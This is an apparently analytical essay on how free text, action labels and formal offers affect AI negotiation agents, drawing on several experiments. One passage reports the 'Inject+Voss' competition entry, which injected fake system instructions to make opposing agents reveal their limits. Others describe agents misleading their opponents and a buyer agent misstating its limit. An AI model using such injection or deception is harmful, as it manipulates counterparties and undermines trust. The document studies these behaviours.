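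The loss also depended on how much delay shrank each side's gains. When each round of waiting shrank both sides' gains by 10%, removing text lowered the agreement rate only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%. When each round shrank the buyer's gain by 60% and the seller's by 10%, removing text lowered the rate from 99.3% to 94.6%.

Results for individual models vary much more than the averages suggest.

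| Model | Buyer's surplus share, with / without messages | Efficiency, with / without messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% / 64.1% | 84.6% / 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% / 51.3% | 94.0% / 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% / 40.5% | 98.2% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% / 41.7% | 98.7% / 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% / 45.9% | 99.1% / 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% / 50.2% | 99.8% / 100.0% |
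| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% / 50.0% | 89.8% / 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% / 60.2% | 96.1% / 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% / 91.0% | 98.7% / 97.9% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B account for almost 90% of the total loss of efficiency. The other seven models lost only 0.4 points on average, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, did slightly better without messages.

Removing text shifted the surplus toward the buyer for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and toward the seller for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The other five models showed no statistically significant shift. With nine comparisons, one could easily appear significant by chance, and the result for Gemini 3 Pro (p = 0.033) is the least secure of the four.

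GPT-4o-mini's 24-point jump is also less precise than it looks. The paper's effect sizes imply that its buyer's share had a standard deviation of about 74 percentage points, compared with about 18 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o-mini often agreed to loss-making contracts, which can push one side's share below zero and the other's above 100%.

Liang and Xu conclude that these two OpenAI models bargain better as sellers with language than without it. They may be right, but each model played both sides, and neither side could write once the messages were removed. The GPT-5-mini seller could have lost a means of persuasion, or the GPT-5-mini buyer could have stopped writing things that weakened its own position. The arms in which only one side writes would separate these explanations.

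Qwen3-Max's buyers took about 91% of the surplus both with and without free text, so that split must come from the offers the model makes and accepts.

GPT-5-mini also took more rounds without text, an average of 3.63 instead of 2.43. If a side's gain shrinks by 10% per round, 1.2 extra rounds reduce it by about 12%. The efficiency figures above do not include this loss.

### How many negotiations a test needs

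The agreement rate fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and a small experiment would probably miss the change. A standard check divides the difference between two rates by the random variation expected in that difference. The result, z, is conventionally significant above about 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

The average of the two agreement rates is 97.65%. With 2,160 negotiations per arm,

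z = (0.989 − 0.964) / √(0.9765 × 0.0235 × (1/2160 + 1/2160)) = 0.025 / 0.0046 ≈ 5.4

With 100 per arm, the expected variation grows to 0.0214, and the same gap gives

z = 0.025 / 0.0214 ≈ 1.2

The evidence for the first result is very strong, but the second looks like noise. Liang and Xu's own test, which makes a small correction, gives the equivalent of a z of 5.2. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about 570 negotiations per arm. *LLM Rationalis?* ran 100 per model, so it would probably have missed such a gap even if it had reported agreement rates.

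The z of 5.4 applies only to these nine models under these conditions. To predict the result for a tenth model, it is better to treat each model as one observation. Efficiency fell by an average of 2.6 points across the nine models, with results ranging from a gain of 1.6 to a loss of 10.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 6. Thousands more runs of the same nine models would hardly narrow this interval, so a company should test the model it plans to use.

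If that model is strong, the agreement rate may not show what is lost. The flagship models had no failures in 720 negotiations with text or in 720 without it. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4% in either arm, but a difference that small would matter less to most companies than a shift of a few points in the surplus.

### Games in which free text does harm

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) also varied whether agents could write freely. The benchmark covers more than 80,000 games between 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each pair of models played only some of the 1,320 configurations, so the researchers used regression to estimate the effect of each setting. The table gives the change in efficiency when agents could use free text, across combinations of the other settings.

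| Game | Change in efficiency with free text |
|---|---|
| Dividing a sum of money that may shrink with delay | 0.6 to 1.9 points higher |
| Agreeing on the price of a product | 0.1 to 2.0 points lower, mostly within the margin of error |
| Advising a buyer about a product's quality | 9 to 19 points lower |

The gain in the first game is similar in size to Liang and Xu's result. Efficiency there includes the cost of delay, so messages may have helped agents agree sooner, more often, or both. In the price game, which most resembles the desk sale, free text had no clear benefit.

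In the third game, the price is fixed, and a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad advises the buyer over 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, while the buyer gains only from good products. In the restricted version, the seller sends one of two signals. With free text, buyers bought fewer of the good products and, in most settings, more of the bad ones.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a seller can build trust through consistent behavior when the facts eventually come out, and that free text may only add noise. A buyer can check ten plain recommendations against ten products more easily than ten paragraphs of sales talk. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but the result is a reason not to assume that more expressive messages always carry more usable information. Results from TERMS-Bench also support this caution, since warm and pressuring messages lowered the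 tested agents' share of the gain.

Offers can also affect the outcome more than messages do. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), each side submitted a price and a message at the same time, and a sale took place at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. In some negotiations, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only the range that its opponent's price came from. With all five models tested, the uninformed agent took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although theory predicts that the informed agent should take most of it.

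The informed agents' messages tended to be misleading, according to a model that rated the transcripts, and their opponents were mildly credulous. But the informed agents did not get a better price, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute to the offers. The uninformed agents opened beyond their opponent's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, while the informed ones made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's minimum is $80 may open at $60, while one that knows may consider that bid pointless and start at $85.

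### Why average price is a poor measure

If messages help buyers and sellers equally, their effects on price cancel out. Suppose the desk buyer's complaint about the scratches lowers the price by $5, and the seller's mention of another interested buyer raises it by $5. The average price is the same with and without text, although both messages worked. A company whose agent could write while its opponent could not would gain $5, but a test that gives text to both sides would not show this benefit.

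A similar cancellation can happen across models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer's average share rose only from 53.5% to 54.8%, but the changes for individual models ranged from a 6.6-point fall to a 24.3-point rise.

Failed negotiations have no price, so the average price leaves them out. In the house exercise, each deal was worth $10,000 to the two sides together, whatever the price. The agreement rate was 90.0% with numbers only and 97.2% with speech, so the average value per negotiation rose from $9,000 to about $9,720. Speech therefore added about $720 per negotiation, while the average price changed by only $100.

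The average also doesn't show risk. A dealer who buys hundreds of houses may not care whether prices vary by $3,000 or $10,000 around the same average, but a family buying one house does, because paying $10,000 too much could erase its whole gain.

Even when the average price doesn't change, the words in a negotiation can be related to who does better. Heddaya and colleagues trained simple statistical models on the spoken negotiations to predict whether the price would end above or below the $230,000 midpoint. They hid all the numbers and left out deals at exactly $230,000. Their best model, which counted categories of words, was right only 63.1% of the time. Sellers who asked questions early tended to get higher prices, and buyers tended to do better when they followed an offer with a comparison to another house. These are correlations from 119 negotiations, but reporting only the average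 price would hide them.

A more useful report would give, for each model and role, the agreement rate, efficiency, spread of surplus shares, number of rounds and number of loss-making deals. An average price is worth including if these figures accompany it.

### What a fully specified contract leaves out

Liang and Xu's agents knew the production cost, the retail price, the formula for each side's profit, how quickly delay would shrink the gains, and the two possible levels of demand. Because they knew all this and could put the contract's only two terms into their formal offers, their messages could add little.

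Offers could even reveal demand, the one private fact. In the text arm, buyers who made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so a seller can make a good guess about demand from the offer alone. A buyer might order less to hide strong demand, but it could also use a message to do that.

In the desk sale, by contrast, a buyer who can only bid $95 cannot tell the seller that the top is scratched, that they can collect it today, or that the price depends on the lamp. Unless the designer adds fields for these details, removing text removes them from the negotiation. The television seller who offered free delivery in the 2018 Craigslist study could not have done so with a price alone.

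Removing text can have a much larger effect in games with more to discuss or coordinate. In the supply-sharing game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, the gap in efficiency was about 17 times the gap Liang and Xu found, though the models and rules also differed. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that in a large competition between language-model negotiators run by Vaccaro and colleagues, warmer agents reached agreement more often and created more value when the two sides could trade one issue against another. The competition varied the agents' prompts but did not remove their text, so it is only indirect evidence of what is lost without text.

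The harm from text may also be larger outside these simple games. An agent has more opportunities to mislead its opponent when describing the condition of a used car than when both have read the same list of costs and formulas. Free text lowered efficiency by at least 9 points in Shapira and colleagues' advice game, which had only one hidden fact per round. The net effect of text in a real market could therefore be large, whether helpful or harmful, even if it is small in Liang and Xu's game.

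A company can get a better estimate by testing sales like its own and adding a third arm. For the desk, the first arm would allow messages and a price, the second only a price, and the third a price plus fields for the lamp, the collection date and the desk's condition. If the third arm does as well as the first, the second was mainly missing a few fields, and the company can add them without allowing free text. If a gap remains, the negotiators were using messages for something those fields do not capture, such as explaining a refusal or raising a term the designer had not thought of.

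## What an action label leaves out of a message

Before adding fields for missing terms, a designer has to know what people write when they can write freely. He et al. print one of their Craigslist chats in full, the sale of the $275 television, with a dialogue act beside each message. The buyer had a private target of $192 and opened at $150. The bargaining then went as follows.

| Speaker | Content of the message | Label |
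|---|---|---|
| Seller | $245, with free delivery if the buyer lives near enough | `counter(245)` |
| Buyer | $225, delivered | `counter(225)` |
| Seller | Agrees | `agree` |
| Buyer | Thanks the seller | `agree` |
| Seller | Enters the formal offer | `offer(225)` |
| Buyer | Accepts it | `accept` |

A reader who sees only the labels can misjudge which side conceded more. The labels show the buyer coming up by $75, from $150 to $225, and the seller coming down by $50, from $275 to $225. But if delivery costs the seller $10 and is worth $30 to the buyer, the seller conceded more. The seller keeps 225 − 10 = $215, which is $60 below the listing price, and the buyer in effect pays 225 − 30 = $195 for the television, which is $45 above the opening bid.

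The labels also don't show how good the deal was. On He and colleagues' price score, where the midpoint of $233.50 counts as 0, a price of $225 gives the buyer 0.20 and the seller −0.20. With delivery included, the scores become 0.93 and −0.45, which no longer sum to zero because delivery is worth $20 more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Training an agent on the price score doesn't reward it for finding such a gain. In another of the paper's chats, a seller kept the price of a fitness tracker at the full $60 but promised to deliver it, and the buyer, a bot, accepted. Paying the listing price gives the buyer a price score of −1, the same as making no deal.

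The buyer and seller may also have understood the television deal differently. The seller offered delivery only if the buyer was "not too far". The buyer asked for delivery without repeating the condition or saying where they lived, and the seller agreed anyway. Even the full conversation doesn't settle whether the seller must deliver if the buyer lives 50 miles away. The formal record omits delivery, so a seller who told the buyer to collect the set would still be keeping to it.

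### Content that has no place in a price

An action label leaves out more than side terms and conditions. In the table below, the examples of a limit and a deadline are invented, and the others come from He and colleagues' chats.

| What disappears | Example | What a price-only record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Side term | "Throw in a couple of movies with that DVD player" | The price, if there is one |
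| Condition | "if you are not too far from me" | $245 |
| Reason | "It's still 10 years old" | $225 |
| Question | "Any scratches or problems?" | Nothing |
| Fact about a limit | "I can't pay more than $225" | $225 |
| Deadline or threat | "I need it by Friday, or I'll buy another one" | Nothing |
| Tone | "Okay, that sounds like a deal!" | An acceptance |

The best evidence that this content matters in a real market comes from eBay's German site, where buyers and sellers could originally exchange only numbers when they haggled. On May 23, 2016, eBay let buyers on its website attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer, but buyers on its phone app still could not. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups across 3.3 million negotiations. They estimated that messages raised the chance of a sale by 8 percentage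 points among bargainers who used them, which reduced failures by 14%.

The effect took about four weeks to reach its full size. Over the same period, experienced sellers' messages became more alike, and messages that resembled theirs were more likely to succeed. Backus and colleagues think sellers were learning what to write. Their analysis of the wording is only descriptive, but it fits earlier findings that reasons based on cost work well and that gushing can backfire. It can't show how much of the 14% came from reasons, side terms or anything else, so evidence on each has to come from smaller studies.

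### A sale that no price can save

Suppose a different seller needs at least $240 for the television and the buyer will pay at most $230. No price suits both, so two agents that can only name prices should quit.

Adding delivery can close the gap between the seller's $240 minimum and the buyer's $230 maximum. If delivery costs the seller $10, the seller's minimum rises to $250. If it is worth $30 to the buyer, the buyer's maximum rises to $260. Any price between $250 and $260 now benefits both sides, and at $255 each gains $5. A side term can make a sale possible whenever its value to one side exceeds its cost to the other by more than the gap between their original limits. Here the difference is $20 and the gap is $10.

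A check based only on the price limits would block bids above $230, which would stop the buyer from offering $255. An evaluation based only on those limits would count a purchase at $255 as a $25 loss for the buyer and the failed negotiation as a correct refusal, so the results would not show the missed $10.

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had business students negotiate the sale of a gas station. The most the buyer could pay was below the seller's minimum. But the seller needed help financing a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed people to manage the station. A lower price with a promise of future work suited both, and 24 of the 35 pairs found this deal on their own. Agents that could only name a price could not have reached it.

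In a second study with 76 pairs, the success rate was 39% when buyers thought only about their own role, 76% when they were told to consider the seller's interests and purposes, and 54% when they were told to imagine the seller's feelings. The rate for buyers who imagined the seller's feelings was not significantly better than 39%. Sellers in this last group were the most satisfied with how the buyer treated them, so a pleasant conversation did not reliably uncover the missing term.

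A condition can make a side term affordable. Suppose delivery costs the television seller $10 to a nearby buyer and $50 to a distant one, and half of all buyers live nearby. Free delivery for everyone costs an average of $30, which is as much as it is worth to a buyer. If the seller offers free delivery only to nearby buyers, each delivery costs $10 and is still worth $30 to the buyer. The seller can make this conditional offer without knowing in advance where a particular buyer lives. If the vocabulary had no conditions, the seller would have to offer free delivery to everyone or to nobody.

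### Reasons and limits

The television buyer justified a price of $225 by saying that the set was old. If the buyer had cited a tight budget instead, the seller might have responded differently, even though the message would have had the same label.

Lee and Ames (2017, *"I Can't Pay More" versus "It's Not Worth More"*) found across four studies that buyers who said they couldn't afford more got better counteroffers and more trust than buyers who criticized the item. The difference shrank when sellers had little information about the item's value, perhaps because they then learned something new from the criticism.

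The advantage may not extend to every kind of negotiation. In a 2020 conference poster, *Rationales in Salary Negotiations Decrease Counteroffers*, Clark and Thorsteinson found no difference between these two kinds of reason, though giving either one lowered the counteroffer compared with giving none. The kind of reason mattered in only one of the two studies, but the words changed the next price in both, and a log of prices would not show why.

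### Tone and questions in 180,000 negotiations

The largest body of evidence on tone between AI agents comes from a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The 278 participants wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated over a table, a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, producing 180,098 negotiations. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests).

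Across all negotiations, including failed ones, warm agents earned more points in the contract exercises and created more value with their opponents. Among completed deals, warmth had no significant link to the value created, and warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Warmth therefore seems to have helped by preventing walkouts, with no sign that it led to better terms. Dominant agents closed fewer deals but did better in those they closed.

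MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and its opponents routinely walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. A log of prices and exits would show that the first agent's talks kept failing, but it would omit the hostile messages that probably contributed.

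The competition cannot separate the effect of tone from that of price, because a prompt that asks for warmth may also lead an agent to make softer offers. That could explain why warm agents earned less per deal. TERMS-Bench is better evidence on tone alone because it used scripted prices and varied only the messages. In that test, an opponent's warm messages led the tested agents to concede too much. Among people, hostility sometimes helps too. *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* cites research in which expressing anger about an offer brought faster concessions, even when the anger was feigned.

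In the competition, questions, gratitude and positive language correlated with more deals and more value, while long conversations correlated with failure. These are only correlations, but questions could plausibly help. In the gas-station sale, only the buyer's tendency to consider other viewpoints predicted success, and Galinsky and colleagues suggest this is because the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans.

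A label such as `inquire` shows that an agent asked a question, but not whether the question was useful or meant to stall. He and colleagues rewarded one of their agents for making conversations long. When it was the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other agents. Label counts alone would wrongly suggest that this agent was the most interested in getting information.

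Another competition entry, "Inject+Voss", used its messages to get opponents to reveal their limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. When an opponent later proposed a worse deal than it had revealed it would offer, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The agent was among the best at claiming value, but opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12% of agents. In a record of prices alone, it would look unusually good at judging what others would accept.

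### Deadlines and threats

In their supply-chain experiment, Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. These costs explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in each side's share of the surplus. Model capability, demand and who went first together accounted for the other 10%. A seller who learns that the buyer needs a desk by Friday may therefore ask for quite a different price.

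That result shows the effect of urgency that both sides know to be real. In an ordinary sale, the buyer would have to mention the deadline, and the seller would have to decide whether to believe it. The same applies to a threat to buy elsewhere. A `deadline` field would let an actions-only agent claim a deadline, but it wouldn't make the claim any more credible.

### Adding fields to the offer

The simplest repair is to add a field for the side term. With `offer(price=225, delivery=yes)`, the television record would have been nearly right, and the agents in the $240 and $230 example could have made their deal. But the software would also need a dollar value for delivery, so that the buyer's maximum rises to $260 when delivery is included. The seller's condition would need another field, such as a maximum distance.

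An offer with several fields also lets agents trade one issue for another. Galinsky and colleagues' third study used a job negotiation over eight issues. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and vacation time was worth the reverse. If the points rise evenly and the two sides meet halfway on both issues, each gets 2,000 + 800 = 2,800. If the candidate gets the full bonus and the recruiter gets their preferred vacation terms, each gets 4,000. If they had to settle vacation first, the candidate would have to concede it before knowing whether they would get the bonus in return. A single offer that covers both issues removes that risk without any free text.

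Language models can make some of these trades without text. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three exchange colored chips that each player valued differently. Players could only propose trading a number of chips of one color for a number of another, and accept or decline proposals. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gained about as much overall as people did. But people tended to propose equal numbers of chips, while the models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five for one. The game suited a fixed vocabulary unusually well because the rules listed every color and every player could see what the others held.

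### Adding more labels

A designer could instead keep the messages and label them in more detail, with separate acts for a side offer, a threat or a claim that the buyer can't afford more. Someone then has to apply the labels consistently. Heddaya and colleagues had two trained students mark six acts in the spoken house negotiations, including new offers, comparisons with other houses, and a "push", which is any attempt to persuade the other side to move its price closer to the speaker's. Both students labeled the same 24 transcripts so the researchers could measure their agreement.

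The students' labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. This measure is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labels. The students therefore disagreed 28% as much as expected by chance, with partial credit when their labels for a turn overlapped. The researchers consider this agreement high for judgments about what a speaker is doing, but the labels are still far less certain than an action such as `offer(225)` read from a log.

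Even if annotators agreed on every label, the labels would still leave out content. "I can't pay more" and "it's not worth more" both count as pushes, although Lee and Ames found that sellers respond to them differently. One of the paper's examples of a repeated offer is a remark that the other person still thinks $240,000 is too high, which mentions an old price without offering it again. When the researchers tried to predict which side would get the better price, predictions from the act labels were generally worse than predictions from the words themselves. Narrower labels might help, but annotators would also have finer distinctions to disagree about.

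Automatic labeling causes other errors. He and colleagues' parser treats the word "deal" as a sign of agreement unless the message also contains a word such as "not". The buyer who wanted a couple of movies with the DVD player ended the sentence with "and you have yourself a deal." Under the published rules, that message would probably be labeled `agree`, although it adds a new demand. Such an error would do little harm in that system, which closed a sale only through a formal offer and acceptance, but if software closed sales based on the label, the buyer would have bought the player without the movies.

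### Reading the terms afterwards

Another option is to let agents write freely and have a second model extract the terms later. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the final quantity and payment from each conversation, even though their agents also filled in formal fields. When the model found no valid terms, a simple program searched for the last structured proposal.

The researchers then had a model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeat the extraction for 300 negotiations, including all 24 that had run out of rounds. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal. For the 276 deals, they agreed on every quantity and on every payment except one, in a contract where an agent had put the price per unit in the field for the total payment.

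Mistaking a unit price for the total payment is rare, but the resulting error is large. If 80 units sell for $45 each, the buyer owes $3,600. The units cost the seller $30 each to make, or $2,400 in total, so the seller earns $1,200. If the software takes $45 as the total payment, the seller appears to lose $2,355. Liang and Xu searched all their negotiations for this mistake and found four cases. Correcting them changed the average surplus shares by at most 0.2 percentage points. A company that had to pay under one of those four contracts would care more about the error in its own contract than about the average.

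This near-perfect agreement is little evidence that the extractors would agree on side terms, because they knew they were looking for two numbers. Two models given the television chat and a form with only a price box would both write $225 and miss the delivery. A form with a delivery box would make them decide whether the distance condition still applied, which is unclear from the conversation. Extraction after the sale also comes too late for the buyer and seller to clear up the misunderstanding, which they could do if the software showed them the extracted terms before either accepted.

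### Terms that nobody listed in advance

Each of these repairs works best for terms that the designer already has in mind. One Craigslist buyer offered $20 if the seller kept the helmet. A designer who had listed delivery, pickup and accessories might still not have provided for a term that removes an item from the sale. The gas-station deal depended on a sailing trip, which the buyer didn't know about until the seller mentioned it. The designer of a general sales agent could not have known about it either.

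A longer list covers more of these terms but soon becomes unwieldy. Ten yes-or-no fields allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Fan's experiments with long output forms also suggest that some models would reason less well while filling one in.

Adding a field to the form changes the negotiation as well as the record. A `future_job` box would show every gas-station buyer the idea that 61% of the pairs in the 39% group failed to find or use. That hint should help a company that only wants more deals, but it would prevent a researcher from testing whether an agent can discover the term on its own.

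A designer can cover the remaining cases with a text field for other terms, as long as someone checks the entries before the deal becomes final. The entries will also show which terms are common enough to need their own fields. Delivery probably is in second-hand sales, but agents will still need the text field to propose rarer terms, such as a job for a seller who is about to go sailing.

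## Judging whether the recorded action shows what the agent intended

The trained buyer in the cologne sale made its last bid with the tag `[BUY] $30`. Liu and colleagues argue that such tags make an agent's intent "verifiable" without another model having to interpret the transcript. In their prompt, they tell the agents that the action defines the "real intention" of the message.

The tag confirms what the buyer offered. If the seller accepts, the buyer owes $30, whatever either side wrote. But the tag doesn't show whether the buyer would have paid more, and the other two records of that turn conflict on this point.

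| Record | Content | The most the buyer would pay, going by this record |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Even $35 is within the $56 budget, and a bid of $30 will put pressure on the seller | Up to $56 |
| Message | The buyer can go no higher than $30 | $30 |
| Action | `[BUY] $30` | $30 or more |

Software can read from the log what an action commits the agent to do under the rules, but an observer has to infer what the agent was trying to achieve, because agents can take the same action for different reasons. One buyer may reject $100 because it can't pay that much, another because it hopes for $90, and a third because it misread the price as $1,000. All three rejections have the same effect on the sale, but only the third comes from an error that needs fixing.

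The commitments alone are enough to close a sale and calculate each side's gain. But a company that wants to know whether its agent bargains honestly, or whether it will do as well against a different opponent, also has to learn something about the agent's intentions.

### Beliefs or commitments

Researchers argued about this distinction long before language models could bargain. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents was an association of companies and universities that wrote standards to let agents from different makers communicate. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines 22 kinds of message by the beliefs and intentions of the sender. The basic one is `inform`. Agent i may send it to agent j about a statement φ only if

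Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that i believes φ. The second means that i does not think j already has a view on whether φ is true. The purpose of the message is to make j believe φ.

The standard builds its bargaining messages from `inform`. An agent accepts a proposal by informing the other side that it intends the proposed action to happen under the stated conditions. It rejects a proposal by informing the other side that it has no such intention and giving a reason. In the standard's example, a buyer turns down 50 boxes of plums because the price is too high. Under the formal definition, the buyer must believe the reason, but the reason need not have caused the rejection, since causes are hard to establish.

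Definitions like these work well when agents share a goal. A scheduling agent that knows why another agent turned down Tuesday can suggest Wednesday afternoon, even if no programmer anticipated the exchange. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which proposed the language behind the standard, similarly argues that agents able to reason about communication can follow flexible protocols, and that developers can add a new service without specifying how it relates to all the others. Bargainers could benefit too, since a seller who learns that the buyer dislikes the scratches can offer to repair them.

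But bargainers often have a motive to hide what they believe. If someone buying a desk with a limit of $120 rejects a price of $100 and claims to be unable to pay it, the buyer has violated the standard's definition of a rejection. The seller cannot detect this, because the violation depends on what the buyer privately believes.

FIPA acknowledged much of the problem. A footnote places agents that don't want to be sincere, perhaps because they are protecting confidential information, outside the standard's scope. In another note, FIPA says that an agent may bid one price while being prepared to accept a different one. The standard also leaves open how to test whether an agent conforms to its formal definitions. Those definitions prevent agents from repeating an agreed price, which is a good way to catch a misunderstanding. Once two agents have agreed on $95, neither may inform the other that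 the price is $95, because each knows that the other already believes it.

Singh (1999) argued that defining messages by agents' beliefs and intentions doesn't suit most systems with several independent agents. Different designers build the agents in different ways, so outsiders have no uniform method of determining what each one believes. He proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create, using a logic that describes change over time.

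Suppose a seller offers a desk at $100 until noon. Under a rule based on commitments, the seller must honor that price for a buyer who accepts in time. If a buyer accepts at 11:40 and the seller refuses, the log is enough to prove the breach, without inspecting either agent's code or guessing at its motives. Auctions already work this way, since a winning bidder owes the price even if the bid was a mistake.

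Software built around the standard shows how hard the belief-based definitions were to apply. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a platform for building agents, did not explicitly account for the meanings of messages. The guide's add-on checks messages for consistency. For example, it prevents an agent from sending an `inform` message that contains an action instead of a statement, but this check cannot detect a lie.

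Commitments also fail to cover some claims. The cologne buyer broke no commitment when it claimed that $30 was its limit, because it had never promised to reveal its limit. A market can attach commitments to some claims, for example by requiring a seller who mentions a rival bid to give that bid's number in the market's records. It could not do this for a private limit, which exists only in the buyer's instructions.

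When strangers bargain, their commitments are a better basis than their aims for deciding who owes what. But anyone who wants to predict or improve an agent still needs some idea of its aims, and has to infer them from incomplete evidence.

### What a rejection reveals

Suppose half of all buyers cannot pay $100 for the desk and always reject that price. The other half can pay it but reject it 60% of the time, hoping for something better. Out of 100 buyers, 50 reject because they have to and 30 because they choose to. The chance that a buyer who rejects cannot pay is therefore

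50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5%

Before the rejection, the chance was 50%, so the seller has learned only a little. A message could give the seller more information, depending on how often each kind of buyer would send it. Suppose every buyer who cannot pay writes "I can't go that high", and some of the 30 who could pay write the same thing.

| Share of the 30 who also write it | Chance that a buyer who writes it cannot pay |
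|---|---|
| 100% | 50 / 80 = 62.5% |
| 50% | 50 / 65 = 76.9% |
| 10% | 50 / 53 = 94.3% |
| None | 50 / 50 = 100% |

If every buyer who rejects writes the sentence, the chance stays at 62.5%, the same as after the rejection alone. A more moving sentence would not help the seller either if both kinds of buyer used it equally often.

The 60% can also change once sellers react to rejections. Suppose every buyer who cannot pay $100 would pay $90, and sellers drop to $90 after any rejection. A buyer with a limit of $120 then gains $30 by rejecting and waiting, instead of $20 by accepting at once. If such buyers don't much mind waiting, they will all reject. The chance after a rejection is then 50 / (50 + 50) = 50%, so the seller learns nothing from it. What a seller has learned about rejections from past negotiations may therefore stop being true once sellers act on it.

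Some agents take every refusal at face value. The chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues included hand-programmed agents that tracked what each chip might be worth to the other players. When a player refused a trade it could have made, these agents ruled out every set of values under which the trade would have benefited that player. An agent using the same logic in the desk sale would conclude that any buyer who rejects $100 cannot pay it, and would be wrong 37.5% of the time. This inference was safe in the experiment because the programmed agents played against one another, and all accepted any profitable trade they had the chips for.

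The researchers were more cautious in their analysis. They judged the quality of players' proposals using only accepted ones, because a rejection could be a strategic signal or a sign that the proposer had misjudged demand. They also excluded trades in which a player lost value, since those might reflect reciprocity, signaling or a mistake.

### Similar gains from different behavior

The same experiment shows that a final score can reveal little about an agent's approach. In it, 216 people played 144 nine-turn games, and language models and the programmed agents then started with identical chips. The programmed agents gained the most, reaching 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest version of the game. They asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

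GPT-4o gained as much as people did but made more generous offers, while people favored equal exchanges. The recorded trades show this difference but not the reasons for it. Trading three chips for three looks fair, but it is also the easiest trade to work out, and it may not be equal in value because a chip worth $0.20 to one player may be worth $0.90 to another. The researchers interpret people's preference for equal exchanges as concern for fairness, partly because people emphasized fairness and cooperation in a survey after the game. What people said therefore helped to explain their trades, although they may prefer to give a flattering reason.

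The models' generosity is just as hard to explain. Qian and colleagues suggest several causes, including training on cooperative conversations and a lack of feedback about results, but say their analysis cannot separate limits on reasoning from social norms or built-in biases. The cause matters to a company that wants tougher bargaining, since a planning tool could help if the model concedes because it plans poorly, but may change little if the model concedes because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

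### Comparing private notes with offers

A company that tests its own agent can also read the agent's private reasoning. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues asked each model to note privately which terms it would accept before it wrote to the other side, then compared these notes with its offers. They counted a mismatch if, for example, a model playing Alice noted that she needed four slices of a shared pizza and then proposed taking three. A consistency score of 1 meant no mismatches. In negotiations between copies of the same model, scores ranged from 0.79 for Claude 2 and Google's chat-bison to 0.91 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

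Those models are obsolete, but the test can still be reused, and it catches only offers that are too generous. If Alice would accept four slices but demands six, the test counts her as consistent, even if she says six is her minimum. A high score shows that an agent stays within its own limit, but it is little evidence that the agent is honest.

A second measure compared a model's offers with its own estimate of what the other side would accept. If a model offered more than it thought necessary, the researchers counted a mismatch. Consistency scores ranged from 0.61 for chat-bison to 0.92 for GPT-4. Consistency did not guarantee deals, since when GPT-4 played against a copy of itself, the two private positions matched in only 28% of games.

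The study's "hard" agreements required matching notes as well as the agreement phrase, so they depended on what the agents believed. Under a rule based on commitments, as Singh proposed, two agents that accept the same recorded terms have a deal even if their notes differ. The notes can only help explain how a misunderstanding arose.

Newer models also fail to use what they have written in their notes. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested this in May 2026, mainly with Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. In its car negotiations, some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Another model then extracted each agent's beliefs about the other side from its private reasoning. By the middle of the talks, agents with the list scored above about 0.7 for accuracy on the other side's five main priorities. Part of that score could come from repeating the list, but agents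 without it also did better than chance.

Accurate beliefs should have helped the side that had them. The table gives each side's average result on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
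| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

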